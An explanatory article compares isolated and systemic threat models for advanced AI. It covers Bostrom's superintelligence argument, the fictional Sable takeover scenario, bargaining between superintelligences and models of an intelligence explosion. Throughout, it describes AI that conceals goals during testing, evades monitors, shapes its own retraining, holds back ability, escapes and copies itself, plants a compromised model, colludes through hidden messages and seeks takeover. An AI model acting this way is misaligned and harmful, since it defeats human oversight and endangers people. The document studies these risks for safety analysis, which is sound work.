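# Isolated and systemic threat models for advanced AI

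## Two ways to model the danger from advanced AI

A threat model describes a possible harm, who or what would cause it, and the steps that would lead to it. Security engineers have long written threat models for computer networks, and researchers who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted the practice. Catastrophic here means harm on the scale of millions of deaths or a severe breakdown of political order. Most of these researchers' threat models belong to one of two families. In the first, the danger comes from a single AI system that acts on its own, pursues a goal nobody intended and becomes powerful enough to achieve it. In the second, the danger comes from interactions among many AI systems and the developers, firms and institutions around them, so the harm may have no single culprit.

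A threat model identifies dangers plausible enough to deserve attention, without forecasting that they will happen. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, compares this to NASA's planning for a space mission, in which engineers look for plausible failures without trying to prove that any of them will occur. Bales assumes a certain picture of the future, rather than arguing for it, and examines what follows. He assumes that power stays spread among many governments and firms, that change comes slowly enough for people to keep up with it, and that no AI agent that seeks unlimited resources appears. Each assumption rules out part of the story in which a single AI agent takes over. Because Bales states his assumptions openly, it is easy to see that his threat model and a takeover story need not contradict each other, since they may describe different futures.

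In his slides *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Shah divides a threat model into a development model, which covers how powerful AI comes about, and a risk model, which covers how that AI leads to catastrophe. He argues that both should use the same notion of powerful AI. For example, an author who expects AI to arrive as thousands of copies of a commercial product, but describes a catastrophe caused by a single AI, needs to explain how the first leads to the second.

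People decide what to test, monitor and regulate based on their threat model. *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, illustrates this with biological weapons. Openly released AI looks dangerous if the feared actor is a terrorist group, but it may look desirable if the actor is a state military, which will have capable AI anyway, because open release helps everyone else defend themselves. Similarly, someone who locates the danger in a single AI will test that AI before release and put legal duties on its developer, while someone who locates it in interactions between AI systems will want tests of whole groups and duties on the firms that connect them. Practice so far has focused heavily on individual AI systems. In August 2026, Anderson observed in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the reports developers publish alongside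 new AI models contained almost no tests of groups.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, objects to the term "threat modeling" because it suggests an attacker, and some AI risks have none. The objection is fair, but people now use the term for risks with or without an attacker often enough that it is worth keeping.

### Agents, instances and two misleading words

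An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the usual construction, in which a large language model sits inside software that lets it plan, act through tools, observe the result and repeat. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own task and context. Ten instances of one model can be counted as ten agents or as one piece of software, and much of the dispute between the two families of threat model is about which count matters.

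A misaligned AI pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. This definition implies that the AI has goals, but according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026; lead writers Casper, Mindermann and Galeev), scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals today's AI systems have, if any. Much research therefore uses a weaker definition, which counts an AI as aligned if it behaves as intended. But scenarios in which a lone AI seizes power usually require it to have a goal that persists from one situation to the next.

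An isolated threat model attributes the danger to a single AI agent with its own goals, while a systemic threat model attributes it to the interaction of many AI systems, people, firms and institutions. "Isolated" here does not mean "sandboxed", which describes an agent that its operators confine to a controlled environment to contain its mistakes. A sandboxed agent can contribute to a systemic failure, and the agent in an isolated threat model has usually escaped its sandbox or never had one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "systemic risks" differently, to mean effects on jobs and human autonomy, and lists loss of control separately, under malfunctions.

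### Accident, misuse and structure

By 2014, most writing about AI catastrophe focused on a single agent. *Superintelligence*, published that year by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gave the fullest argument that one system might overpower all its rivals. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler offered an alternative, in which advanced AI takes the form of many bounded services instead of one agent. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) took a policy perspective and added a third category, structure, to the usual division of AI risk into accident and misuse.

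Misuse means using AI unethically, for instance to fake a voice for a fraud. An accident happens when an AI system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, when the chain of causes is often much longer. A technology can also create danger by changing people's incentives and the environment in which they make decisions. Their example is the European railway system before the First World War, whose interlocking timetables required fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation and, on one prominent reading, helped to bring on a war that many of the parties saw as defensive. Historians still argue about this, but the logic doesn't depend on the history, because trains can run exactly as designed, with nobody misusing them, and still make a war more likely.

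Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose imagining that one agent behaved differently and asking whether the risk would fall. If a more careful engineer or a better-behaved machine would have prevented the harm, the older categories work well enough. If the risk would stay about the same, the cause is structural, and it makes more sense to ask how conditions became so dangerous than which event triggered the harm.

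Real cases rarely fit just one of these three categories. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in 2018, for example, the accident had a structural cause. Commentators blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive car would compare badly with competitors' cars and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. The three categories also don't match the two families of threat model exactly. A misaligned agent is an extreme kind of accident, but many agents together can also produce an accident, and a systemic threat model has to cover such accidents as well as structure.

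### One company, two explanations

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control inside a company roughly as people no longer being able to reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt what the AI changes before serious harm follows. This could happen at a software company that has handed most of its work to AI agents, which write the code, test it and run the servers while a small staff sets tasks and approves exceptions. The staff might discover that they cannot tell what is running on their machines, undo the recent changes or stop the agents in time to protect customers.

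In the isolated explanation, one coding agent came out of training with a goal the company did not intend, perhaps to keep itself running with ever more computing power. It behaved well in tests because it could distinguish them from real work. Once it had access to the company's code, it widened its own permissions, weakened the monitoring and left itself ways back in. An investigator who suspects this will study what the agent's training rewarded, what the agent can do, and what it does when it has a chance to misbehave. The relevant measurements are capability evaluations, propensity tests, and checks for an AI that understates its abilities or hides its misalignment during testing. The fix is to retrain or withdraw that AI.

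In the systemic explanation, the safeguards weakened without any agent having a hidden goal. Managers granted exceptions to the permission rules when work was urgent, and engineers deleted alarms that had never caught anything. Agents wrote more code, but the number of reviewers did not grow. Carlucci and colleagues call this correlated control drift. Each adjustment is reasonable by itself, but the same pressures drive them all in the same direction, so safeguards meant to back each other up weaken together.

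They describe three further ways in which controls that work as designed can decay:

- An upgrade changes the agent's behaviour overnight while the monitoring remains tuned to the previous version.
- Agent-written tests and documentation accumulate until reviewers are judging the agent's work largely by the agent's own standards.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation before or alongside the code, and end up confirming what it was supposed to do instead of checking what it does.

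Anthropic and OpenAI say their monitoring happens after an agent's session has ended, so a warning may arrive when the code is already in use. An investigator testing this explanation would measure the delay between an alert and an intervention, the amount of agent-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of permission exceptions. Carlucci and colleagues argue that capability, alignment and propensity tests would reveal none of these problems.

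Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents about a generic AI developer and have not confirmed that any of these patterns occurs in practice. The method behind the drift finding also assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, which is false if an agent is deliberately evading its monitors. Each explanation can therefore miss the cause that the other focuses on. Both can also be true of the same incident, since a misaligned agent can operate more easily in a company whose controls have drifted. Carlucci and colleagues recommend using both kinds of analysis, and cost seems to be the only good argument against doing so.

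### Many copies of one AI in one company

Now suppose that every agent in the company is an instance of the same AI model. This is realistic. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) already listed several products that used multiple instances on one task. Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that businesses generally did not connect their agents deliberately, but that coding was the main exception.

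Such a company does not fit neatly into either family. The instances have separate tasks and may not know of each other, so they are not obviously one agent. But they are hardly independent, since one developer trained them all and one company governs them all. Reid and colleagues point out that the same flaw can appear in identical form in every instance, which does not happen in a workforce of people who think for themselves. This is usually called correlated failure. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) also reports from experiments that instances in similar situations make similar choices, and that "isolated problems can quickly become systemic failures".

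Many classic threat models concern an AI that keeps a secret goal across all situations. Anderson concludes that evidence that no instance has such a goal is less reassuring than it seems if something in a shared workspace can push many instances into the same bad behaviour at once. He also notes that one could treat the whole group as a single agent that is less aligned than its members. The isolated threat model would then apply to the group instead of the individual.

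Researchers can test whether a group can be worse than its members. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 business tasks both to single agents and to teams of agents built on the same AI model. The teams did better on the business goal but followed the model developer's published rules of behaviour less closely. One task was to build a news recommender for a dataset in which false stories drew more views. Single agents added hard-coded safeguards in 30 of 50 runs, while teams relied on a language model's predictions alone in 37 of 50. Transcripts suggest two causes: managers split the work into pieces so narrow that the ethical constraint was lost, and reviewers approved each other's work without objecting.

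Safety was not compositional, since a group could be unsafe even when each member was safe working alone. The gap between group and individual safety nearly disappeared in two of three settings when Claude Opus 4.5 replaced the older Opus 4.1, and with OpenAI's models it appeared only in some scenarios. Better training of individual models sometimes makes the group safer, but nobody can yet predict when it will.

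### Five questions for any threat model

Five questions drawn from the company example help distinguish threat models in thought experiments, laboratory results and real break-ins.

1. What carries the dangerous goal, if anything does? It might be an AI model, one running instance, a group of instances or a firm. In the drift version of the company's bad morning, nothing carried it. The answer shows whether removing one component would end the danger.

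2. How concentrated is capability? One agent can impose its will on a company, or on the world, only if it is far ahead of everything that could oppose it. Bales excludes this by assumption, at least for the world as a whole, and most takeover stories require it. Capability may also lie scattered across a group in which no member could do the damage alone.

3. Do the AI systems act as one? Instances can fail together merely because they are alike, without exchanging a message. Coordination is a different matter, since it lets a group do things its members could not. And a common origin does not guarantee a common purpose: when Anthropic gave three instances of one AI model incompatible tasks on a shared machine, they began to sabotage each other's work.

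4. Does the harm need a misaligned AI at all? If it does, making AI systems reliably do what people intend is the main defence. If it does not, success at that would leave the danger standing. The Singapore Consensus allows for such a route to loss of control, in which AI systems gradually accrue economic, cultural and governmental influence.

5. Who could notice and stop it? Reid and colleagues show how quickly the answer changes with the setting. A company that runs every agent itself can reach all of them. Once several organisations share a platform, each can act alone only on its own agents, and on the open internet no central authority exists. Even the first setting is less secure than it sounds. Carlucci and colleagues found that AI developers' public safety documents name someone with the authority to expand an AI's deployment and nobody with the matching authority to cut it back,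 though such a person may well exist inside the companies.

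## The single superintelligence: Bostrom's argument and the Sable scenario

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked what would happen if an AI came to exceed humans in general intelligence as humans exceed gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. He did not predict when such an AI would arrive. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university reconstruction of his argument, concludes that an explosion of machine intelligence is a serious possibility and that, if one happens, human extinction is a plausible default outcome. The argument has five premises.

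1. Capability and goals can come apart. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called this the orthogonality thesis: almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He assumes that intelligence means skill at finding means to an end, so that a cleverer AI need not be a kinder one. The thesis concerns which minds are possible, and it leaves open which ones developers will build. To get from there to danger, Bostrom also needs the claim that nobody knows how to give an AI a chosen goal reliably.

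2. Very different goals call for the same means. This is instrumental convergence. Whatever an AI wants, it will probably get more of it by staying switched on, keeping its goals unchanged, becoming smarter, and acquiring better technology and more resources. The premise assumes an AI that plans far ahead and wants something without a natural limit. An AI that only wants to sort today's post has little use for a second power station.

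3. A misaligned AI conceals its aims until it is strong enough. Bostrom calls the moment it stops pretending the treacherous turn. In his example, an AI with the goal of pleasing its sponsor works out that the surest method is to turn him into a "grinning idiot". If nobody can stop it, it does so at once, and otherwise it keeps the idea to itself. Such an AI must know that people are watching, hold on to the same goal through further training, and judge correctly when resistance would fail. Its overseers must also be unable to read its intentions directly.

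4. The first superintelligence can gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all its rivals together. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (3)* (2014), a philosophical commentary, calls this the first mover thesis. It holds only if the leading AI improves faster than others can copy it, which depends on growth models and on how large leads between AI projects tend to be.

5. The AI uses its advantage to form a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the top. When Bostrom (2006), in *What is a singleton?*, introduced the term, he said a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and that a good one might solve coordination problems that defeat a world of independent powers. The danger is that nobody remains who could correct its goal. This last premise assumes that the AI wants to use its lead and that fear of retaliation does not hold it back.

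Dropping one premise changes the outcome but does not always improve it. If AI systems could not hide their goals, developers would have a good chance of finding the misaligned ones in testing. If no AI ever gained a decisive lead, a misaligned AI would still be one dangerous power among several.

The premise of concealment is hard to test because it predicts that an AI will behave well in tests where good behaviour would otherwise be evidence against the premise. Researchers can test parts of it, such as whether an AI recognises an evaluation or behaves differently when it believes nobody is watching, but they cannot test the complete treacherous turn without an AI strong enough to carry it out.

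### The Sable scenario

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares turned this argument into a story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and Soares is its president. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. They are also not hopeful about prevention. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) recalls that Yudkowsky announced "death with dignity" as the institute's new strategy in April 2022, in what was ostensibly an April Fool's joke.

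The story takes up one of the book's three parts. According to SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it is set in the near future, when a company named Galvanic finishes training an advanced reasoning model, Sable. Sable has a long-term memory, so it learns from what it does. It reasons mostly in strings of numbers that people cannot read. It performs better the more machines it runs on, because the machines share memories and what they learn.

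Galvanic sets Sable to work on hard mathematics for sixteen hours across 200,000 processors. Each processor produces a hundred units of thought per second, for a total of more than a trillion. A person thinking one word per unit would need about fourteen thousand years to think as much. During the run, Sable works out that it wants things Galvanic does not. The company has alarms for this, which it validated on earlier models, but Sable's thinking has drifted into concepts of its own, so the relevant alarm does not go off. Sable also knows that Galvanic will train it further the next day on the basis of its answers, so it thinks in ways that will lead the training to strengthen the habits it wants to keep.

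One of the problems is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Sable could prove it but holds back because a proof would draw attention. When the book came out, such a proof was a fair symbol of ability beyond any existing AI. But mathematical ability alone would not let an AI overpower anyone, so the danger must come from Sable's other traits, mainly its memory, its secrecy and its unity across all those machines.

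From then on, Sable tries to rely less on people at each stage. At first it depends on Galvanic's machines and has to look useful. Copies then escape the company's control and acquire money, computing power and human helpers, many of whom do not know who they are working for. When Galvanic makes a smaller, cheaper model from Sable, copies of Sable break in and replace it with a version that serves Sable's ends. Sable also builds narrow AI models that obey it, including one specialised in biomedicine, and a pandemic follows in several waves. The damage makes people more dependent on AI, which gives Sable more machines and work. By the time its interests openly conflict with humanity's, people cannot resist, and they die out.

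### How far Sable acts alone

Sable has no rival in the story, but it runs on hundreds of thousands of processors, sends copies into other companies and relies on people until late in the plot. Yudkowsky and Soares address whether such a system counts as one AI in a footnote to *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page of the book's online supplement. They define "a single AI" as any amount of thinking machinery that does not seriously compete with itself as it grows. Copies that work towards the same end are therefore parts of one AI, though they regard how to count them as mostly a matter of words.

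By that definition, Sable acts alone because its parts agree, however many there are. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, similarly suggested in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that a million copies of a few models might amount to about ten minds. Bostrom also treats a group as a single agent if all its members commit fully to a common goal, and calls such a group a superorganism. The members need not be copies of one original, and copies can train for different jobs, such as accounting and engineering.

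In the book, Sable's machines agree almost automatically because they share their memories and function as one mind. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that AI in Context dropped this feature from its video of the story. In the video, Sable runs as many separate copies and reasons in words, like a larger version of current language models, and the ending is the same. AI in Context takes this as a sign that a dangerous AI might not require any new architecture.

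But separate copies have to keep cooperating, a problem the original Sable does not have. Bostrom notes that creating a superorganism requires a partial solution to the control problem, because someone must be able to make many agents with the same final goal. Anthropic's experiment with incompatible tasks suggests that present-day models get much of their purpose from the task in front of them. A copy of the retold Sable would need a goal that outweighs whatever its current user asks for. That isn't impossible, but it is an extra assumption, and Drexler's objection that a set of agents does not automatically make one agent applies directly to it.

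A group of copies might not need to be superintelligent. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* considers AI systems that are only as capable as people but very numerous. It compares them to a huge, growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. This argument doesn't require superintelligence, but it still assumes that the copies share a goal, so it depends even more than the Sable story on the copies continuing to work together.

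The firms matter as well. Galvanic trusted alarms it had tuned to earlier models, a lapse that Carlucci and colleagues also list among the ways ordinary controls decay. Its hurry to sell a cheaper model gave Sable another opportunity. A systemic analyst would find plenty to study in these lapses, but without Sable's goal they would have led to bad software and perhaps a scandal, not extinction.

### Why many AIs might end as one

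One hope is that several superintelligences would hold each other in check. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) compares a future with a single superintelligence to one in which many AIs compete and cooperate in a fairly stable balance for a long time. Bostrom considered such multipolar worlds in his eleventh chapter and doubted they would stay multipolar.

One reason is that a second race may follow. Suppose two projects reach superintelligence three days apart and neither can overpower the other. If research then runs a thousand times faster than human research, the three-day lead equals about eight years of work at the human pace, and the next breakthrough could give the leader a decisive advantage. Bostrom adds, however, that if spying and copying speed up as much as research does, the lead is no more of an advantage than it was before.

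The leader may also be more willing to attack. Digital minds can keep backups, so the threat of losing nine-tenths of its population to retaliation would deter a digital aggressor much less than a human government. Scale also helps the leader, because a state or firm with perfectly loyal staff loses little to office politics and supervision and can grow larger than any human organisation. Bostrom takes this point from Carl Shulman, who imagined a government with a police force of billions of copied digital minds, regularly replaced with fresh copies before their loyalties can drift.

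Several powerful AIs might also form a singleton by agreement. They would gain a great deal from avoiding war, and to enforce a treaty on their most vital interests they would need an agency stronger than any of them, which would itself be a singleton. Bostrom thought this might happen almost immediately. Without a treaty, some coalition might win a war, or the fighting might never end.

The treaty would not necessarily leave people out. Bostrom hoped the parties might settle on some norm of fairness, if humans had first passed on their values. He argued against relying on many AIs because someone would still have to make each one serve its owners, and conflict among the AIs would add to that unsolved problem.

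Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic. They think it is hard to predict whether one AI will come to dominate, but they expect that several AIs would respect one another's property and not humanity's. In their analogy, a person who takes eggs from a hen does not get a reputation as a thief among other people. They also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions, and require humans to obey. Nobody could say when that arrangement would collapse, but few would expect the mice to stay in control.

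### A bargain between two superintelligences

Two AIs with nothing in common might prefer a deal to a war. Suppose A has a 60 per cent chance of winning and B has a 40 per cent chance, and the war would destroy 30 per cent of all resources and leave the rest to the winner. A can then expect 0.6 × 70 = 42 per cent of the original total, and B can expect 0.4 × 70 = 28 per cent. If they split everything 60/40 without fighting, A gets 18 percentage points more than it could expect from war, and B gets 12 more.

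Other splits would work too, as long as A gets between 42 and 72. A prefers peace if it gets more than 42, and B prefers peace if it gets more than 28. The width of this range is the 30 points that war would have destroyed, so a more destructive war leaves more room to agree. This assumes that each AI values resources in proportion to their amount and cares only about its expected share. An AI content with a modest, certain share would have even more reason to accept a split.

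The deal requires both AIs to have a reasonably accurate idea of their relative strength. If each believed its own chance of winning was 75 per cent, each would demand at least 0.75 × 70 = 52.5 per cent, and the two demands would add up to 105 per cent. Milder overconfidence would not rule out a deal, because agreement remains possible until the two estimates add up to about 143 per cent.

A treaty between growing powers also has to bind them after their strength changes. Suppose A uses its 60 per cent share to grow until it would win a war nine times out of ten. A could then expect 0.9 × 70 = 63 from war, which is more than the treaty gives it, so it has reason to attack. B could expect only 7. If B sees this coming, it does better to fight at the start, when it can still expect 28.

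Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligences could manage it, perhaps by inspecting each other's minds, redesigning themselves so that others can verify their honesty, or jointly building a third AI that both trust. Bostrom is less sure that monitoring would become easy, because new methods of inspection would come with new methods of concealment. A decision-maker could also order a violation and then erase its memory of the order before the inspectors arrive. Bargaining can fail even with perfect monitoring. An AI that could bind itself irrevocably might declare that it will accept nothing less than 71 per cent. The other AI would then have to choose between 29 per cent and a war worth 28 per cent to it, and if both made such declarations at once, they would fight.

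If humanity were a third party with a 1 per cent chance of winning the war, it could hold out for 0.7 per cent of the total by the same arithmetic. That would be enough for people to live comfortably if the total is the resources of many star systems. But they would have to rely on a promise from AIs that keep growing stronger and whose minds they could not inspect. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, people invited to help design a trusted new AI could not tell an honest proposal from a swindle. If humans cannot enforce the agreement, their share may fall to nothing, however carefully everyone negotiated it.

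The same calculation comes out differently today because people still own the power stations, chip factories and data centres. Their bargaining position is strongest before any AI has outgrown them, which is a reason to settle terms early or, as Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer, not to build such an AI at all.

### Objections and replies

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, criticises the book for offering vague theory illustrated with parables, including Sable, instead of evidence. The book's defence is that one can foresee where a situation leads without foreseeing the route, as in its example of the city of mice. That justifies inventing the details of Sable's plan, but it doesn't establish that our situation resembles that of the mice. Establishing that would require evidence for the argument's premises.

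Others ask why Sable has no competitors. Yudkowsky and Soares answer, in *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, that small differences in ability can have very large effects. A nuclear chain reaction that yields 0.98 neutrons for each one spent dies out, while one that yields 1.02 explodes. They expect a similar threshold between today's AI and an AI that can develop its own technology, and they point out that AlphaGo, the first AI to beat a human at Go, and ChatGPT each had almost no equal on release. But they acknowledge that rivals caught up with ChatGPT. Its early lead gave it no way to stop them. They also admit that a single AI made the story easier to write, and say their argument does not need the threshold, since a group of AIs could carry out the same plan. Without the threshold, their case depends much more on the bargaining argument.

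A third line of criticism concerns motives. In *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, 80,000 Hours lists the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* among the main critiques. Carlsmith's question is a good one, because orthogonality and the difficulty of passing on human values show at most that an AI's motives may be strange. A strange AI could still follow instructions in every situation that matters. Bostrom would answer with instrumental convergence. An AI with the wrong final goal has reason to resist correction once it understands its position, so a belated attempt to change its values will fail. This argument is persuasive for an AI that already has a fixed, far-reaching goal, but much less so for one whose motives are a loose collection of habits.

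Developers might also set AIs to watch or compete with each other. The reasoning is that AIs misaligned with people are probably misaligned with one another too, so developers need not trust any of them. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues against this approach, as do Yudkowsky and Soares in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* They compare it to a few children governing a city of sociopaths by rewarding informers from a treasure chest, which works until the sociopaths can take the chest. They add that separately trained AIs can already exchange messages that people do not notice.

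Hidden messages give AIs a way to collude, but the AIs also need a reason to trust each other. The deal between A and B failed when either side misjudged its strength or could not commit itself to the terms, and today's AIs have no known way to prove their intentions to one another. If AIs ever gain ways to do so, developers may gain some of them too. Playing AIs off against each other therefore looks more promising for systems near human level than for the superintelligences that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

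*AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes a different way for people to keep a share, which is to trade with AIs. AIs would be allowed to own property and make contracts, so that they benefit from peace and stand to lose from conflict. One reader replied that AIs would soon do every task better and more cheaply, except perhaps work that customers value because a human did it, and that people would survive only through benevolence. Trade could well keep the peace while AIs still need human work and infrastructure, but Sable's whole strategy is to end that period.

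### Sable and the five questions

Every copy of the AI model shares its dangerous goal, so deleting one instance would achieve little once others are running elsewhere. Withdrawing the model before any copy escapes would end this particular threat, but another developer might still build a similar model, which is why the book's title begins with "If Anyone".

Capability is extremely concentrated by the end of the story, but at the beginning Sable could not survive without Galvanic's electricity. Sable's copies act as one because they share a goal and, in the book's version, a memory. Several separate superintelligences would have to strike a bargain to act as one, and their success would depend on whether they could commit themselves to it and judge each other's strength.

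The harm requires a misaligned AI. If developers learned to give AI systems the goals they intend, that would remove the cause of the Sable scenario. An aligned singleton could still be a disaster if it served a tyrant, but that would be misuse, which Yudkowsky and Soares are not describing.

Only Galvanic is in a position to notice what Sable is doing, and its best opportunity is during the sixteen-hour run, before Sable has money, helpers or copies of itself outside the company. Customers see a useful product, and governments see nothing unusual until the pandemic, when many of the people fighting the disease are already asking an AI for help.

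## Fast takeoff: would AI-run research put one system far ahead?

Sable faces no competition because no other company has anything like it. Whether a real AI could get into that position depends largely on how fast AI improves once it is about as good as the people who build it. A three-month lead over the next company would mean a somewhat better product if AI improves slowly, but it might mean the decisive strategic advantage that Bostrom's argument requires if AI improves very quickly. A fast takeoff, meaning a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within days to months, therefore makes an isolated threat model more plausible. A slow takeoff leaves many systems with comparable abilities.

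The usual reason to expect a fast takeoff is that AI will take over the research that improves AI. Better AI would do better research, which would produce still better AI, a loop called recursive self-improvement. The loop might speed up or stall, and even if it speeds up, several companies might advance together.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky debated this with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to rewrite its own code would get better at improving itself. Human researchers cannot rewrite their own brains, so he thought their steady progress was a poor guide to what would follow. He thought one project, perhaps a small one, might go from unremarkable to unstoppable in weeks or even hours. Part of his evidence was that a human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same structure,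 yet humans have a space programme and chimpanzees do not.

In Hanson's history of economic growth, the output of foragers doubled over a couple of hundred thousand years, that of farmers in about a thousand, and that of industrial societies in about fifteen. He thought another jump of the same kind might bring doublings within weeks or months, but he expected the whole economy to speed up together. As he read the record, most progress comes from many modest improvements by different people, and these leak out or their owners sell them. To leave everyone behind, a single project would have to do without nearly everything the rest of the world could offer, and Hanson saw little in the history of firms to suggest that one could.

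The two disagreed more about where AI's growth would happen than about how fast it might be, so evidence that AI is speeding up does not settle their dispute.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky restated his side in more economic terms. The paper's central quantity is the return on cognitive reinvestment, or how much ability an AI gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. Growth sustains itself if each improvement makes possible more than one further improvement of the same size, and otherwise dies out if it makes possible less than one. Yudkowsky argued from human evolution that returns to better brains had not fallen sharply. He had almost no data about AI, because hardly any AI had yet helped to build AI, and he presented the paper partly as a call for proper models.

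### When research feeds on itself

Tom Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, have since built models of this kind. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) asks what would happen if AI did all the work of improving AI software while the stock of chips stayed the same. Software here covers algorithms and data, and its level measures how much a developer gets out of a given amount of computing power. If that level doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of the same quality.

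A simple version of the model needs two equations. Let *S* be the level of software and *I* the total research effort so far:

S = I^r

dI/dt = S

In the first equation, each doubling of total research brings *r* doublings of software. In the second, the rate of research is proportional to the level of software, because AI does the research.

To double *S*, total research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of software therefore requires 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the doubling before it, because the easy ideas go first. But the AI researchers are also twice as productive as they were one doubling ago. Dividing one factor by the other gives the time each doubling takes, relative to the last:

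2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1.2, each doubling needs about 1.78 times as much research as the last but takes only 0.89 times as long, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, each doubling needs about 2.69 times as much research and takes 1.35 times as long, so progress slows down. If r is exactly 1, each doubling takes as long as the last.

Suppose the first doubling takes a month. With r at 1.2, the tenth takes eleven days, and software improves a thousandfold in a little over six months. With r at 0.7, the tenth takes more than fourteen months, and a thousandfold improvement takes about four and a half years. AI improves AI in both cases, but progress speeds up only in the first. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* starts from the same observation, that positive feedback accelerates growth only under certain conditions.

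With r at 1.2, the equations also predict infinitely good software after about nine months, a sign that they leave something out, since real software must run into limits somewhere. The formula describes growth before those limits, and even above the threshold, each early doubling takes only slightly less time than the one before. A very abrupt takeoff requires either r well above 1 or a large jump in speed when AI takes over the research.

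### Estimates of r

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho published some of the main estimates in 2024. Erdil and Besiroglu are also among the critics of the Sable story. The three studied kinds of software for which they could measure both effort and the resulting improvement. Their central estimates were about 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program, and about 1.4 for image recognition. Both estimates have wide margins, and neither kind of software is a language model.

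Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, rely heavily on those estimates. They let r vary between 0.4 and 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle, which covers both the fizzle and the explosion. They add three things that the two equations lack: an initial 2- to 32-fold jump in research speed when AI takes over, diminishing returns to having many researchers work in parallel, and a limit on how good software can get. They estimate about a 60 per cent chance that an explosion compresses more than three years of ordinary progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it compresses more than ten years into that time.

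These probabilities depend on some very rough inputs. In the discussion under *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson says he estimated the ceiling by asking various people how far efficiency could improve and having others review their guesses. He calls the results "especially speculative". He also agrees with a reader that the true uncertainty is much wider than the model's, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

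### Chips and experiments

The most important objection is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and the model holds the number of chips fixed. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, doubling the number of AI researchers speeds up research by a factor of only √2, or about 1.41, and each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last. With r at 1.2, this factor is about 1.26, so progress slows down. It would accelerate only if r were above 2.

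Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If doubling software efficiency halves the chips needed per experiment, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, and the original formula applies again. They point out that algorithmic improvements have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. They expect the same effect to shorten training runs, which would otherwise slow progress because a company has to wait for each new model to finish training.

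Much then depends on whether researchers can use small experiments to predict what will work in the largest models. If some ideas can be shown to work only at full scale, the savings won't help with those. The historical record provides little evidence on this, because research staff and computing power grew together for most of it, and nobody has yet observed the number of researchers multiply while computing power stayed constant.

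### What three months is worth

When two companies are on the same path of improvement, three months apart, the size of the leader's advantage depends on how fast capability doubles. If it doubles every six months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(3/6), or about 1.4. If it doubles every two weeks, three months contain six and a half doublings, and the leader is about 90 times ahead. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete has recently doubled about every three and a half months. By that measure, a three-month lead puts a company ahead by a factor of about 1.8.

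Accelerating growth also widens the gap between the leader and its rivals over time. In the two runs above, the first doubling took a month. When the leader finished its tenth doubling, it would be ahead of a rival three months behind by a factor of about 70 with r at 1.2, but only about 1.1 with r at 0.7.

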